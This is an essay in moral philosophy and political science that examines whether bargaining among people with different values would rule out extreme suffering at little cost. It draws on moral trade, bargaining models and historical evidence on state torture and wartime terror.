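# Whether bargaining among diverse values would cheaply rule out extreme suffering

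## Extreme suffering, value systems and moral trade

The cheap-compromise argument in moral philosophy is roughly that bargaining among people with different values should prevent extreme suffering, because preventing it requires little sacrifice under most value systems. Most of its proponents are writers who give priority to reducing suffering, and many of them have the far future in mind, when new technology might allow suffering on an unprecedented scale. The argument draws on ethics for its account of the worst suffering and on economics for its account of when two parties will strike a deal.

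### Extreme suffering and its causes

Extreme suffering can be defined by how it feels and what it does to the sufferer. Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories* sorts pain in humans and other animals into four levels: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Pain here includes fear and distress as well as pain from injury. Disabling pain prevents most activity and nearly all enjoyment. Excruciating pain, such as that of severe burns, takes up all of a sufferer's attention, and sufferers do not normally tolerate it even for a few seconds.

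The philosopher Magnus Vinding's *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* instead defines the worst suffering as the kind that the sufferer judges no good could ever outweigh. Where a sufferer cannot make such judgements, suffering of similar intensity also counts. One of Vinding's cases is Dax Cowart, who suffered terrible burns in a gas explosion in 1973. Cowart later earned a law degree, married and lived what he considered a happy life, but he still held that no happiness could make up for what he had gone through.

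The two tests probably identify much the same cases. But the exact threshold matters to the argument that a compromise would require little sacrifice, because a higher threshold rules out fewer practices, so everyone else would have to give up less.

A suffering-focused view is a moral view that gives primary or special weight to reducing suffering, above all extreme suffering. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, treat being suffering-focused as a matter of degree. Most such views leave room for other values, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) points out, but they differ in how much. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, describes milder views on which an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. Stricter views give some suffering lexical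 priority, meaning that no amount of other goods can justify a net increase in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to draw out the stricter intuition with a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Some people would accept the torture to get the forty years, while others would refuse because, for them, the bliss would not make up for it.

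These differences affect bargaining. Someone with a milder view would trade suffering against other goods at some rate, however steep. Someone with a lexical view would give up any amount of other goods to prevent the worst suffering, and would allow more of it only in a trade that prevented at least as much elsewhere.

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a vastly larger scale than any that has existed on Earth. Suffering can be extreme without approaching this scale, as when a single prisoner is tortured. Factory farming does not qualify either, even though the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to DiGiovanni. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, reserves the term for suffering several orders of magnitude beyond what exists today.

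Baumann also sorts s-risks by cause, and the sorting works just as well for suffering on a smaller scale:

- Agential suffering is suffering that an actor brings about on purpose. A penal system with deliberately cruel punishments is an example.
- Suffering can also be a side effect. Producers on factory farms want cheap meat, and miserable conditions happen to be the cheapest way to get it.
- Natural suffering needs no agent at all, as when a wild animal starves.

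The obstacle to bargaining differs in each case. A farmer who is indifferent to his hens will change his methods once somebody covers the cost. A man who wants his enemy to suffer would have to give up the suffering itself, which is what he wants. With hunger in the wild, there is nobody to bargain with, and the only obstacle is the expense of relieving it.

### When a deal is possible

A value system is whatever a person or group uses to rank outcomes as better or worse. It can be a moral theory, a religion, self-interest or, most often, a mixture. Economists already combine moral and self-interested preferences when they describe what a person wants, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Moral Trade* (2015), so their theory of bargaining applies to moral disagreements with little change.

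*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) starts with the sale of a house. Aruna will sell for no less than £50,000, and Mohan will pay no more than £70,000. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal. Here, Aruna keeps the house and Mohan keeps his money. The bargaining range is the set of prices at which both prefer a deal to no deal, which here means any price between £50,000 and £70,000. A sale inside this range is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it is better for at least one party and worse for neither.

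Better alternatives narrow the range of prices that suit both sides. Muthoo supposes that the housing market might pick up while Aruna and Mohan are still haggling, so that Aruna would make £3,000 by selling to someone else and Mohan would gain £7,000 by buying elsewhere. The range then narrows to between £53,000 and £63,000. Where the price lands within a range also depends on how impatient each side is. Without those alternatives, Muthoo expects them to agree on about £60,000 if they are equally impatient, but if Mohan is desperate for a house and Aruna is in no hurry, she may get £69,000.

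Ord applies the same picture to moral views. Each available option has a pair of scores, (c₁, c₂), for how choiceworthy it is on the first party's view and on the second's. The default, which is what happens if the parties make no deal, has scores (d₁, d₂). An option is a Pareto improvement on the default if c₁ ≥ d₁ and c₂ ≥ d₂, with at least one strictly greater. Ord calls c₁ − d₁ the moral surplus for the first party and c₂ − d₂ the moral surplus for the second. Each party compares the deal with the default only on its own view, so nobody has to convert one party's scores into the other's, which no one knows how to do.

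### Victoria and Paul

A moral trade is an exchange that each party accepts because it makes the world better by their own moral view. Ord's main example is about two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries, and thinks animals don't matter morally. He likes many vegetarian dishes but mostly eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. Each is slightly frustrated that the other won't make what looks like a small sacrifice for a good cause.

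So they make a deal. Paul becomes a vegetarian, which he would never have done for the animals' sake, and Victoria raises her giving to fight global poverty from about $100 a year to 1 percent of her income. Several hundred dollars a year now go to the cause Paul cares about most. Victoria values poverty relief too, though not enough to have given that much for it alone, and in return she roughly doubles how much she reduces animal suffering. Neither has persuaded the other of anything, but both think, for different reasons, that the world is better than it would have been without the deal.

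The trade works because Victoria and Paul care most about different things, and each can give the other what they ask for while giving up little. The argument that bargaining would rule out extreme suffering relies on the same structure, since it assumes that other parties would give up little by preventing such suffering. Similar values can be worse for trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could reach a very good future, imagines two people who both prize worship but disagree about which deity to worship. They have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

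People who are outright opposed on an issue can also make a deal if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, so they give it the whole $2,000 instead.

Ord's formal definition is somewhat wider than the one above, covering any trade that differences in moral views make possible. It therefore includes Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat. Ord calls this a mixed moral trade, because the stranger gains only money, and reserves "pure" for trades that both sides regard as a moral improvement. Mixed trades will be important where people cause suffering for profit.

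A moral trade improves the world in the view of the people who make it, but Ord says that outsiders may think it makes the world worse. He also regards a lack of trust between the parties as the main practical obstacle to such trades.

### Four ways to arrive at one ban

Trade is only one way for people who disagree to end up with the same policy. In an imaginary town, crowds gather to watch dogs attack a chained bear. Sixty of the town's hundred voters enjoy the baiting, and forty find it abhorrent. The forty own a meadow that the sixty want for a horse fair.

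In a trade, the opponents of bear-baiting would open the meadow for the fair, and the fans, who would rather have the fair than the baiting, would agree to a ban. No one's opinion of bear-baiting would have changed, so if the opponents later closed the meadow, the fans would have no reason to keep to the ban.

A compromise deals only with the disputed question and settles somewhere in the middle, for example by allowing baiting on one day a year and calling the dogs off early. This falls short of a ban, although a series of such steps could end in one. A compromise is also harder to reach than it looks, because the fans already have everything they want on this question. Any halfway rule leaves them worse off than the default, so they have reason to accept it only if they fear something worse, such as riots or a total ban after the next election. If the deal includes the meadow, they have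 a reason to agree even without such fears.

Ord discusses a related problem in which two people could achieve more by working together on one project for an afternoon, but each thinks joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone on their own. Both might do better than working alone if they tossed a coin to choose the project or agreed on a side payment. For instance, the person whose project they choose could redirect some donations to a charity that the other prefers.

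Moral convergence would mean that the fans come to believe baiting is wrong. The ban would then take away nothing they still value, and it wouldn't depend on the meadow. Political theorists often set this possibility aside. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster 1986) describes a family of theories, including social choice theory, in which politics seeks the best compromise between fixed and irreducibly opposed private interests. Convergence requires that interests or values can change.

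It is also stronger than agreement on a policy. Ord mentions a utilitarian and a Hindu who both promote vegetarianism, for very different reasons. John Rawls called such an alliance a modus vivendi, and contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, in which the parties cooperate "for the right reasons". People with many different moral views already agree in this looser way that severe suffering is bad, but how much they would give up to prevent it is an open question.

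Forethought doubts that moral convergence will go very far. People have done little moral reflection so far, so views that are close together now may end up far apart after much more of it. Some apparent convergence is also the result of pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so they seem to have come to believe in a change that was first forced on them.

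A majority vote doesn't require the two sides to agree. In the town as it stands, baiting survives by sixty votes to forty, however strongly the forty feel. If eleven fans change their minds, the ban passes, and the other forty-nine lose their entertainment and get nothing in return. A vote doesn't account for how much each person cares, which is what a trade depends on. Voting can also go against the suffering-focused side in less obvious ways. Forethought notes that a majority may ban things that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly.

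Real legislatures mix these methods. Ord describes an independent senator who holds the balance of power and backs several of the government's bills in return for the one policy the senator cares about most. The record would show an ordinary majority vote for that policy, even though a trade secured it. The existence of a ban is therefore weak evidence that bargaining produced it.

### Many values and many holders of power

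The argument that compromise would prevent extreme suffering with little sacrifice requires people to have different values, since people with the same priorities have no moral differences to trade on. It also requires those who care about suffering to have something the others want. Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose one lord owns the bears, the meadow and the town guard. The townspeople may hold a dozen moral views and still have nothing to offer him. Now suppose every household owns an equal share of the land but everyone loves bear-baiting. Power is evenly spread, but that does not help the bears.

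Forethought lists concentrated power as an obstacle to moral trade, arguing that a small ruling group is less likely to include people with the right moral views. Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, suggests spreading future technological capabilities so that, ideally, no single actor could cause an s-risk, though he admits that concrete ways to do this are hard to see. The condition about single actors matters because if power passes from one ruler to a hundred and each can still cause such suffering alone, a deal to prevent it has to hold with every one of them.

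## The argument that preventing the worst suffering costs other values little

Most people who cause or tolerate suffering want something else, such as cheap food or an untouched landscape, and could often get nearly as much of it in some other way. Someone who cares intensely about the suffering may therefore be able to offer them more than they would lose by stopping. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) describes how such exchanges can turn zero-sum games, where one side gains only what the other loses, into positive-sum games, where both gain. This section's argument applies the same idea to the worst suffering, where those who want to prevent it should gain the most.

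### What its proponents claim

In *Reasoned Politics*, a book about how politics could reduce suffering, Vinding (2022) says that most people would probably support policies that reduce suffering if the personal sacrifice was small enough. He thinks that the vast majority lean at least slightly towards reducing the suffering of others, that few want to increase it, and that people could prevent much of today's suffering with very little sacrifice. On bargaining, he argues only that people who prioritize reducing suffering will generally get better compromises if they take other people's values into account.

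Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, writes for a narrower audience of longtermists, people who give priority to how the long-term future goes. Some of them mainly want to prevent human extinction, and others mainly want to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann argues that large-scale conflict is bad for both aims, so both groups should want competing powers to compromise. He expects technology to help. Cultured meat, for example, would spare animals without anyone having to change their diet. But by his own account, longtermists can mostly agree that the well-being of all sentient beings matters, so their common ground is weak evidence about everyone else. The Center for Reducing Suffering claims more broadly that preventing worst-case outcomes is already common ground between several value systems.

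The essayist Brian Tomasik relies more on bargaining. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), he ranks promoting compromise among the most important projects for people who want to reduce suffering, and thinks the future could be many times worse without compromise.

Forethought comes closest to making the whole argument. It imagines a future in which most people care little about the welfare of digital beings (minds that run on computers). If the majority could improve that welfare without giving up much, the minority who do care could bargain with them to improve it considerably. Forethought compares this to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he might get most of the coins, because most collectors would rather have his money. He won't get all of them, since some are in museums and some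 owners are too attached to theirs to sell.

None of these texts claims that bargaining would rule out extreme suffering altogether. Vinding and Baumann say that compromise helps, Tomasik says that it helps a great deal, and Forethought's claim depends on other values having to give up little. The argument in this section combines these claims into a stronger conclusion than any of the texts draws.

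### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik's main example has two competing ideologies. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including all the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if it means getting rid of most wildlife habitats. Both groups are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will be able to impose its values on everything within reach.

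Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. They are equally matched, so the expected value of fighting is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for each.

But the ecologists may care more about species diversity than about the number of animals, and more about big, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could propose to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulated animals that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as total victory. Each side would get about 60 for certain instead of a gamble with an expected value of 50.

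This gain depends on the shape of what economists call the frontier, a curve that shows the most one side can get for each score the other side might have. If every point for the welfarists cost the ecologists exactly one point, the frontier would be a straight line, and no deal could give both sides more than the gamble does. Tomasik's frontier is concave, which means that it bulges outwards. For illustration he uses the formula

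E = 100 − W²/100,

where W is the welfarists' score and E is the ecologists'. The welfarists' first 10 points cost the ecologists only 1 point, because the welfarists can start with changes that the ecologists hardly mind. Their last 10 points cost the ecologists 19. When W is 60, E is 64, so both sides do better than 50.

The numbers are made up, and some ecologists would consider the loss greater. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know there were predators in his woods and said "robot beasties" would satisfy him less. The deal also leaves 40 percent of the suffering animals in place, which is a larger problem for the argument that compromise requires little sacrifice. In the model, both sides have good reason to prefer compromise to fighting, but the compromise would eliminate the suffering only if the frontier stayed almost flat until the welfarists had nearly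 everything they wanted.

Bargaining might rule out the most extreme suffering with little sacrifice of other values if the people who want to reduce suffering asked for nothing more. Even then, preventing the last cases could require large sacrifices. Tomasik suspects that robot animals would also have to suffer somewhat to function, though they would at least be spared the pain of being eaten alive.

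His second example has a similar gap. A robotics company trains its robots with an algorithm that works extremely well but makes them suffer. Robot welfarists campaign for a ban, and after a long fight in the legislature, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company then uses the algorithm much less, but keeps the uses that matter most to it, the ones it would have demanded the most to give up. Nothing in the example suggests that the robots in those cases suffer less intensely than before.

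Later in the essay, Tomasik describes a deal that could go further. Many factions want to run computations that involve suffering. Negative utilitarians, who in the strictest version think that only reducing suffering matters, persuade them to switch to algorithms that use slightly more resources but don't involve suffering. In exchange, the negative utilitarians give up stars and planets that they would otherwise have had some chance of controlling. Tomasik compares the suffering to pollution and the deal to the kind of bargain that the economist Ronald Coase described, in which people harmed by a factory's smoke can pay the owner to stop. If the deal covers every use of the painful algorithms, it has the same effect as a ban.

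### Five premises

The strong conclusion follows if five things are true:

1. Preventing extreme suffering takes little away from what people with other values want.
2. No powerful party values the suffering itself.
3. Someone with resources cares enough about the suffering to pay for its prevention.
4. The parties have a price, and each judges a deal by what it gains from the deal itself.
5. The parties can make deals and keep them, and the bargaining does not itself create suffering.

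The cost in premise 1 is what would be lost by replacing a practice with the next best way of getting the same thing. In *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a review of Baumann's book on s-risks, Rozas (2023) warns that creating huge numbers of artificial sentient beings could be very cheap and profitable, for instance for use in experiments. This would be a strong incentive to create them, but it doesn't show how much people would lose by stopping. Researchers would lose little if programs that feel nothing gave nearly the same results, but they might lose a great deal if the alternatives were much less reliable.

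How much other values lose also depends on how the suffering is prevented. Suppose a civilisation is flourishing except for a small group who live in agony. Almost everyone would want to help that group, and helping might take few resources. But preventing the agony by preventing the whole civilisation from existing would take away everything that other people value in it, so Premise 1 is only plausible for measures that target the suffering itself.

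Premise 2 is needed because people who want the suffering itself have no substitute for it. Such people may be few, but Vinding thinks there is more room for values to get worse than to get better, so the premise could become less true over time.

In support of premise 3, Vinding cites a survey of about a hundred people in which almost half said that no amount of added happiness could make up for a single minute of very intense suffering. The question was about their own lives, however, and someone who would refuse that minute for any amount of happiness may still give up very little to spare a stranger from it. Forethought considers whether greater wealth would make people more generous. Each further luxury adds less to a rich person's life, so even someone with a weak wish to do good should eventually spend most of their money on it. Billionaires don't yet behave this way. By Forethought's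 estimate, they own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Only part of this goes towards reducing suffering of any kind.

Premise 4 excludes people like the coin owners who won't sell, whether out of sentiment or because they hold something sacred. It also excludes people who would turn down a gain if a rival would gain more.

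On premise 5, Tomasik says his trades depend on clear and robust ways of making and keeping agreements. Peaceful societies have contracts and courts for this, but he expects it to be much harder in the "wild west" of AI development, especially once one faction has won and faces no opposition. Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI will make iron-clad contracts possible, but warns that parties who can bargain can also make threats.

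Premises 1 and 3 are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. If prevention turns out to take a fairly large amount of resources, a party that wants it and has enough to trade can still secure it. A failure of premise 2 is harder to make up for, because one powerful party that values suffering may be enough to defeat a ban that everyone else supports.

### Cost and price

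Premise 1 is about how much one side gives up in a bargain. The other side may have to give much more than that in return.

Suppose A could stop a cruel practice at a cost of $1, and B would pay up to $100 to see it stop. They could agree on any price from $1 to $100, for a total gain of $99. If they split the gain equally, each gets $49.50, so B pays A $50.50, about fifty times what it costs A to stop.

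Prevention is still cheap for society as a whole, which loses only 1. The rest of the payment moves from B to A. But prevention isn't cheap for B. Suppose B has 500 to spend and there are 500 such practices, each run by a different owner. If B paid only the cost of 1 for each, B could end all of them. At 50.5 each, B could end only nine.

Competition might bring the price down if B were content to end any nine of the practices, because the owners would undercut one another to be among the nine. But a ban covers all of them, so each owner can hold out for more, knowing that B needs everyone's agreement.

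The price also rises with how much B cares about ending the practice. If ending it were worth 1,000 to B instead of 100, the equal-split price would rise from 50.5 to 500.5, even though A's cost would be the same. If B gives lexical priority to preventing extreme suffering, and A knows this, A can ask for nearly everything B has. B is also likely to be more impatient than A, since the suffering continues while they bargain, and B's impatience raises the price, as Mohan's did in Muthoo's house sale.

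Even if preventing the worst suffering requires little sacrifice from other values, the people who care most about suffering may be unable to compensate others fully for that sacrifice.

### Who pays, and what power buys

The price of 50.5 assumes that A is free to continue the practice if there is no deal. A different disagreement point would change the price. In the table, A's cost is still 1 and ending the practice is still worth 100 to B, but B has some chance of winning a fight over a ban. Both sides are risk-neutral, and fighting costs nothing.

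| What happens without a deal | Least A would accept | Most B would pay | Equal-split price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carries on | 1 | 100 | 50.5 |
| They fight, and B has a 50% chance of winning | 0.5 | 50 | 25.25 |
| They fight, and B has a 90% chance of winning | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 |
| A ban is already in force | – | – | 0 |

In the second row, A already has a 50% chance of losing the practice, so A loses only another 0.5 by giving it up for certain. B already has a 50% chance of getting the ban without paying, so B will pay at most 50 to make it certain. In general, if B's chance of winning is p, the equal-split price is 50.5 × (1 − p).

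In the last row, A would have to buy permission to resume the practice. A would offer at most 1 and B would want at least 100, so they make no deal and the ban stays. The practice ends in all four cases, much as Coase's reasoning would predict. But B pays 50.5 in the first case and nothing in the last, where A loses 1. Winning a legal ban can therefore be worth far more to people who want to prevent suffering than anyone else loses from it.

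This can also be a reason to wait. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small, but Tomasik thinks it could grow a lot, so he wouldn't settle early for too little. He compares the choice to a startup deciding whether to sell. Waiting can go wrong, as it did for Groupon, which turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and had a market value below that by 2012.

Power affects the terms of a compromise as well as the price of a single concession. In another version of Tomasik's model, the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists have 20 percent, so fighting is worth 80 to one side and 20 to the other. To choose among the possible deals, he uses the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It picks the deal that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible:

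(W − 20) × (E − 80).

On the same frontier as before, this happens when W is about 34 and E is about 88. The welfarists gain 14 points and the ecologists gain 8, but because the welfarists started from 20, they still end up with only about a third of what they wanted. Tomasik accepts that such bargains are weighted by power, in his words that "might makes right". Counting every animal equally doesn't give the welfarists any more influence over the deal.

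The same model gives a rough limit on how much the other side can lose from a ban and still agree to it. Suppose a group that cares only about extreme suffering has a chance p of winning everything, and it offers to give up the fight in return for a ban on such suffering. Without a deal, the other side can expect 100 × (1 − p) points, so it will accept a ban that takes away less than 100 × p points. If the group has a 20 percent chance of winning, it can get a ban that takes up to 20 of the other side's 100 points. If its chance is one in a thousand, the ban has to take less than a tenth of a point. Small groups can therefore succeed only if premise 1 is true to a very high degree.

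*Gains from trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an extreme case of unequal power, a bargain between a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that may or may not own one leaf. If the bargain gave their preferences equal weight, the slug would get a sizeable share of the galaxy's output, and the republic would never agree to that. The post suggests scaling each side's preferences so that what it would gain from full control over the other side's decisions counts as 1. The slug would gain a galaxy and the republic only a leaf, so on this scale even small losses to the republic weigh heavily, and the republic gets its way on almost everything. The slug's feelings about the galaxy's prisons make no difference, however strong they are, because all it can offer is the leaf.

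This rule is also flawed, because it can leave someone worse off than they would be without a deal. In an example from the comments on the post, Alice and Bob each own one unit of some resource. Alice values every unit equally, while Bob gets little from anything beyond his first. The rule gives Bob 1.9 of the two units, which leaves Alice with less than she started with and no reason to accept.

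### Values that always want more

Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists can compromise partly because both groups' values have diminishing returns, meaning that each further gain matters less to them. Some people's values may not have diminishing returns.

With increasing returns, each extra unit of resources is worth more than the one before. Tomasik imagines an agent who wants to build a single happy brain and thinks its value grows with the square of its size. Let M be all the matter within reach. A guaranteed half would give the agent a brain worth (M/2)² = M²/4. A 50 percent chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2, twice as much. So the agent would rather fight at those odds than split the matter evenly. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but he doesn't rule them out.

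Under a ban on extreme suffering, however, the other side could let the agent have all the matter instead of half, on condition that nothing in the building process causes extreme suffering. If meeting this condition were as bad for the agent as losing 5 percent of the matter, the brain would still be worth (0.95M)², or about 0.9M², which is far better than the gamble. The agent would accept the condition until it was as bad as losing about 29 percent of the matter. Increasing returns make it hard to divide resources, but they are much less of an obstacle to restricting how resources are used.

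With linear returns, each extra unit is worth the same, however many one already has. Tomasik's example is a contest between an agent who wants only paperclips and one who wants only staples. If the first has a two-thirds chance of winning everything, it values that chance the same as getting two-thirds of everything for certain. So neither side gains from splitting the resources in proportion to power. They can still gain if they need different resources, as when one needs planets for metal and the other needs stars for energy, or if someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside.

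Forethought generalizes the second case by calling two views resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might both be happy with a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Forethought doubts that linear views will often be compatible in this way. The most efficient way to produce value on each view is probably very specific, and a hybrid might be little better for either side than keeping its own share. Forethought also suggests that linear preferences will matter more as people get richer, because people who have satisfied their ordinary wants are left with the wants that never run out, such as owning more galaxies as collector's items.

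This doubt applies mainly to people who want to fill the same space with different things. Someone who only wants to prevent extreme suffering doesn't need to fill it with anything. Tomasik notes that negative utilitarians would want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but not vast amounts. They would accept a galaxy full of staples, as long as nobody suffered in making them. Linear views that conflict with one another could therefore all be compatible with a ban on extreme suffering.

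But a ban does take more from people whose values have linear returns. Suppose a rule makes production 2 percent less efficient. One of Tomasik's egoists, who wants only a single immortal copy of herself, would hardly notice and would gladly accept the rule in exchange for certainty. Someone with linear values would lose 2 percent of everything they care about, however much they own. By the test above, a suffering-focused group would need more than a 2 percent chance of winning the whole contest to get that person's agreement. If painful methods turned out to be 30 percent more productive than painless ones, that person would lose 23 percent of what they could otherwise have had, and the group would need more than a 23 percent chance of winning.

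## Cruelty as a means to power or profit

Instrumental cruelty is suffering that someone inflicts as a means to something else, such as obedience, deterrence or profit. For example, secret police may beat prisoners to frighten the prisoners' neighbours. The police don't value the pain for its own sake, but they rely on it, since a beating that didn't hurt wouldn't frighten anyone. An egg farmer, by contrast, doesn't rely on his hens' suffering, since he would sell just as many eggs if they felt nothing.

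Premise 1, that preventing extreme suffering takes little away from other values, is true of instrumental cruelty only if another method would achieve the same result nearly as well. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 points and losing it at 0, and terror gives him a 90 percent chance of staying. If bribes and surveillance would give him an 85 percent chance, he loses 5 points by giving up terror, plus what he spends on them. If his chance without terror is only 30 percent, he loses 60 points.

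It is hard to compensate anyone for a loss of 60 points. A ruler who controls a treasury may have little use for more money, and none if he ends up dead or in prison. He would also give up the power to make others keep their side of the deal.

### Terror and obedience

Much of the evidence on whether terror produces obedience comes from civil wars, in which both sides compete for help from the same civilians, including information about who is helping the enemy. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explains in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that the effect of violence depends on how an armed group chooses its victims. When a group uses selective violence, it punishes people for what they have done, so those who obey can expect to be safe. Indiscriminate violence targets people for where they live or which group they belong to, so obeying doesn't keep them safe, and they may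 turn to the other side for protection.

In a later review, *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012), Kalyvas argues that selective violence should therefore be most common where a group has most of the control but not all of it. A group with full control has few defectors to punish, and where the two sides are evenly matched, people are too afraid of retaliation to inform on anyone. US military data on hamlets in Vietnam fit this pattern. The Vietcong used selective violence much more in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they fully controlled, those in dispute or those on the government's side.

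Donald Greer's 1935 study of the French revolutionary Terror of 1793–94 points to the same conclusion. Greer found that most executions took place in Paris, near the frontiers and in regions that had rebelled, and concluded that the Terror was more a weapon against dissent than an expression of ideology. However, as Kalyvas points out, Greer did not adjust for population, and a city the size of Paris would have had many executions anyway. If rulers do use terror mainly where their hold on power is insecure, the rulers who use it most would also risk the most by giving it up.

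Exemplary punishment, hurting a few people to deter many, can work even when the victims have done nothing. In October 1941, German troops burned two villages in northern Greece, Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia, and shot all 207 male inhabitants because a small partisan group had killed some German soldiers. Men from nearby villages then set up watch posts to keep the partisans out, and sometimes caught partisans and handed them over. Resistance in the area faded that winter.

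By 1943 the partisans had become strong enough to protect civilians and punish collaborators, and German reprisals no longer had this effect. After a wave of reprisals killed more than 1,300 villagers that December, German commanders received orders to look for the actual attackers first, though they never fully complied. Kalyvas concludes that indiscriminate terror works when the other side is too weak to protect anyone. But he acknowledges that there is little systematic evidence on how often it backfires, and *Killing Civilians in Civil War*, a later book, cites studies with opposite results. A defense of premise 1 therefore shouldn't assume that cruelty never achieves its purpose.

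Armed groups also use violence to make money. Right-wing paramilitaries took the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja from left-wing rebels neighbourhood by neighbourhood, and kept killing people in areas they already controlled. In a study reviewed by Kalyvas, Gonzalo Vargas traces some of this violence to a trade in stolen petrol and a protection racket. A peace deal that secured the paramilitaries' hold on the city would have left them with these reasons to kill.

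### Why states keep torturing

A state that tortures in one year has a 93 percent chance of torturing in the next, according to *What Stops the Torture?* (Conrad and Moore 2010). If that chance were the same for every state and year, about half of the states that torture now would torture every year for the next nine or ten years.

Torture may persist because it is useful to governments, or because leaders have trouble stopping it. Conrad and Moore treat torture as a problem between a leader and the people who guard and interrogate prisoners. It ends when the leader backs institutions that discourage interrogators from using it, and some liberal democratic institutions make leaders more likely to do so. A leader who agreed to end torture in return for a payment would still have to get every police station to comply.

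Davenport and Appel (2022), in *Stopping state repression*, look at a wider category that includes mass arrests, disappearances, executions without trial and mass killing. They studied 239 spells of large-scale repression between 1976 and 2006 and found that democratization was associated with the spells ending. They found little systematic effect from anything else. Nonviolent movements were the main force behind democratization, but had little direct effect on the repression.

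In an interview about their book, *Democracy Is the Antidote to State Repression* (2022), Davenport says that measures such as sanctions are too weak to affect what rulers care about. Rulers may weigh costs and benefits when they start repressing people, but after that they listen to a small circle and think about whether they can survive. Appel adds that preferential trade agreements seem to make new spells of repression less likely, while economic ties matter little once a spell is under way. An offer of trade may therefore achieve more before the violence starts, when the ruler has less to fear from the people he would otherwise repress.

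These findings count against premise 1, because democratization usually requires a ruler to share or give up the power that the repression was protecting. They are not conclusive, since the collapse of a regime could both bring about democracy and end the repression. Few governments have been offered anything close to what staying in power is worth to them, so the study can't show how they would respond to a very large payment.

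Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* points out that democratic institutions reduce abuses on average but don't always restrain torture. Voters may tolerate the torture of people they fear, and where courts are powerful, leaders have a reason to prefer torture methods that leave no scars.

In *Torture and Democracy*, the political scientist Darius Rejali traces the history of torture methods that leave no marks, including electricity, ice, water, noise, drugs and stress positions. Police and soldiers in the United States, Britain and France pioneered them because reporters and activists were watching and a scarred prisoner could cause a scandal. In the Harper's interview *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy* (2008), Rejali says that people don't believe prisoners who say they were tortured but have no marks. Dictators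 took up the same methods after the Second World War, when their legitimacy and foreign aid came to depend on appearing not to torture.

Aid that depends on a clean record is a kind of payment for ending torture. The dictators kept the aid by hiding the torture, which may have been as painful as before. Efforts to hold officials responsible also had an unwanted effect. According to *Modern Torture as a Civic Marker*, they encouraged torturers to seek allies among politicians and members of the public who were worried about crime.

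### Cheaper substitutes

If torture is a poor way to get information, a government that uses it for that purpose would lose little by stopping. The political scientist William d'Ambruoso argues that torture is likely to produce inaccurate intelligence and damage the memories of prisoners who know something valuable. It also invites retaliation and gives enemies a reason to fight on instead of surrendering. Rejali reaches a similar conclusion. According to History News Network's summary of his view, torture makes a country less safe.

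But a government that wrongly believes torture works will base what it demands for stopping on what it thinks it would lose. Evidence that other methods work better might then do more than any payment to reduce that demand. Such evidence wouldn't help with a government that tortures to intimidate its opponents, because it doesn't need their answers to be true.

Other forms of coercion can also produce good information. In another study that Kalyvas reviews, Rex Douglass argues that the threat of random attack led Vietnamese civilians to tell the government what they knew. Communities that gave more information suffered less indiscriminate violence and more selective violence. So the finding that torture is unreliable doesn't extend to every cruel way of gathering intelligence.

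Armies often choose indiscriminate violence because it seems to take fewer resources. Punishing the right people requires informers, records and trained staff. The German command in the occupied Soviet Union told its officers to keep order through "suitable draconian measures" instead of asking for more troops. In Vietnam, an American adviser complained that forces in his province had fired half a million dollars' worth of shells in a month at targets nobody had observed, while the province's whole intelligence budget was $300. Someone who wanted to spare the villagers could have paid for far more intelligence for a fraction of the cost of the shells.

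This wouldn't necessarily have ended the cruelty. Kalyvas finds that armies tend to become more selective as a war goes on, and the United States did so in Vietnam with the Phoenix program, which aimed to kill or jail individual members of the Vietcong's organisation, or frighten them into defecting. Such a change can spare many bystanders, but the people it still targets may suffer just as severely.

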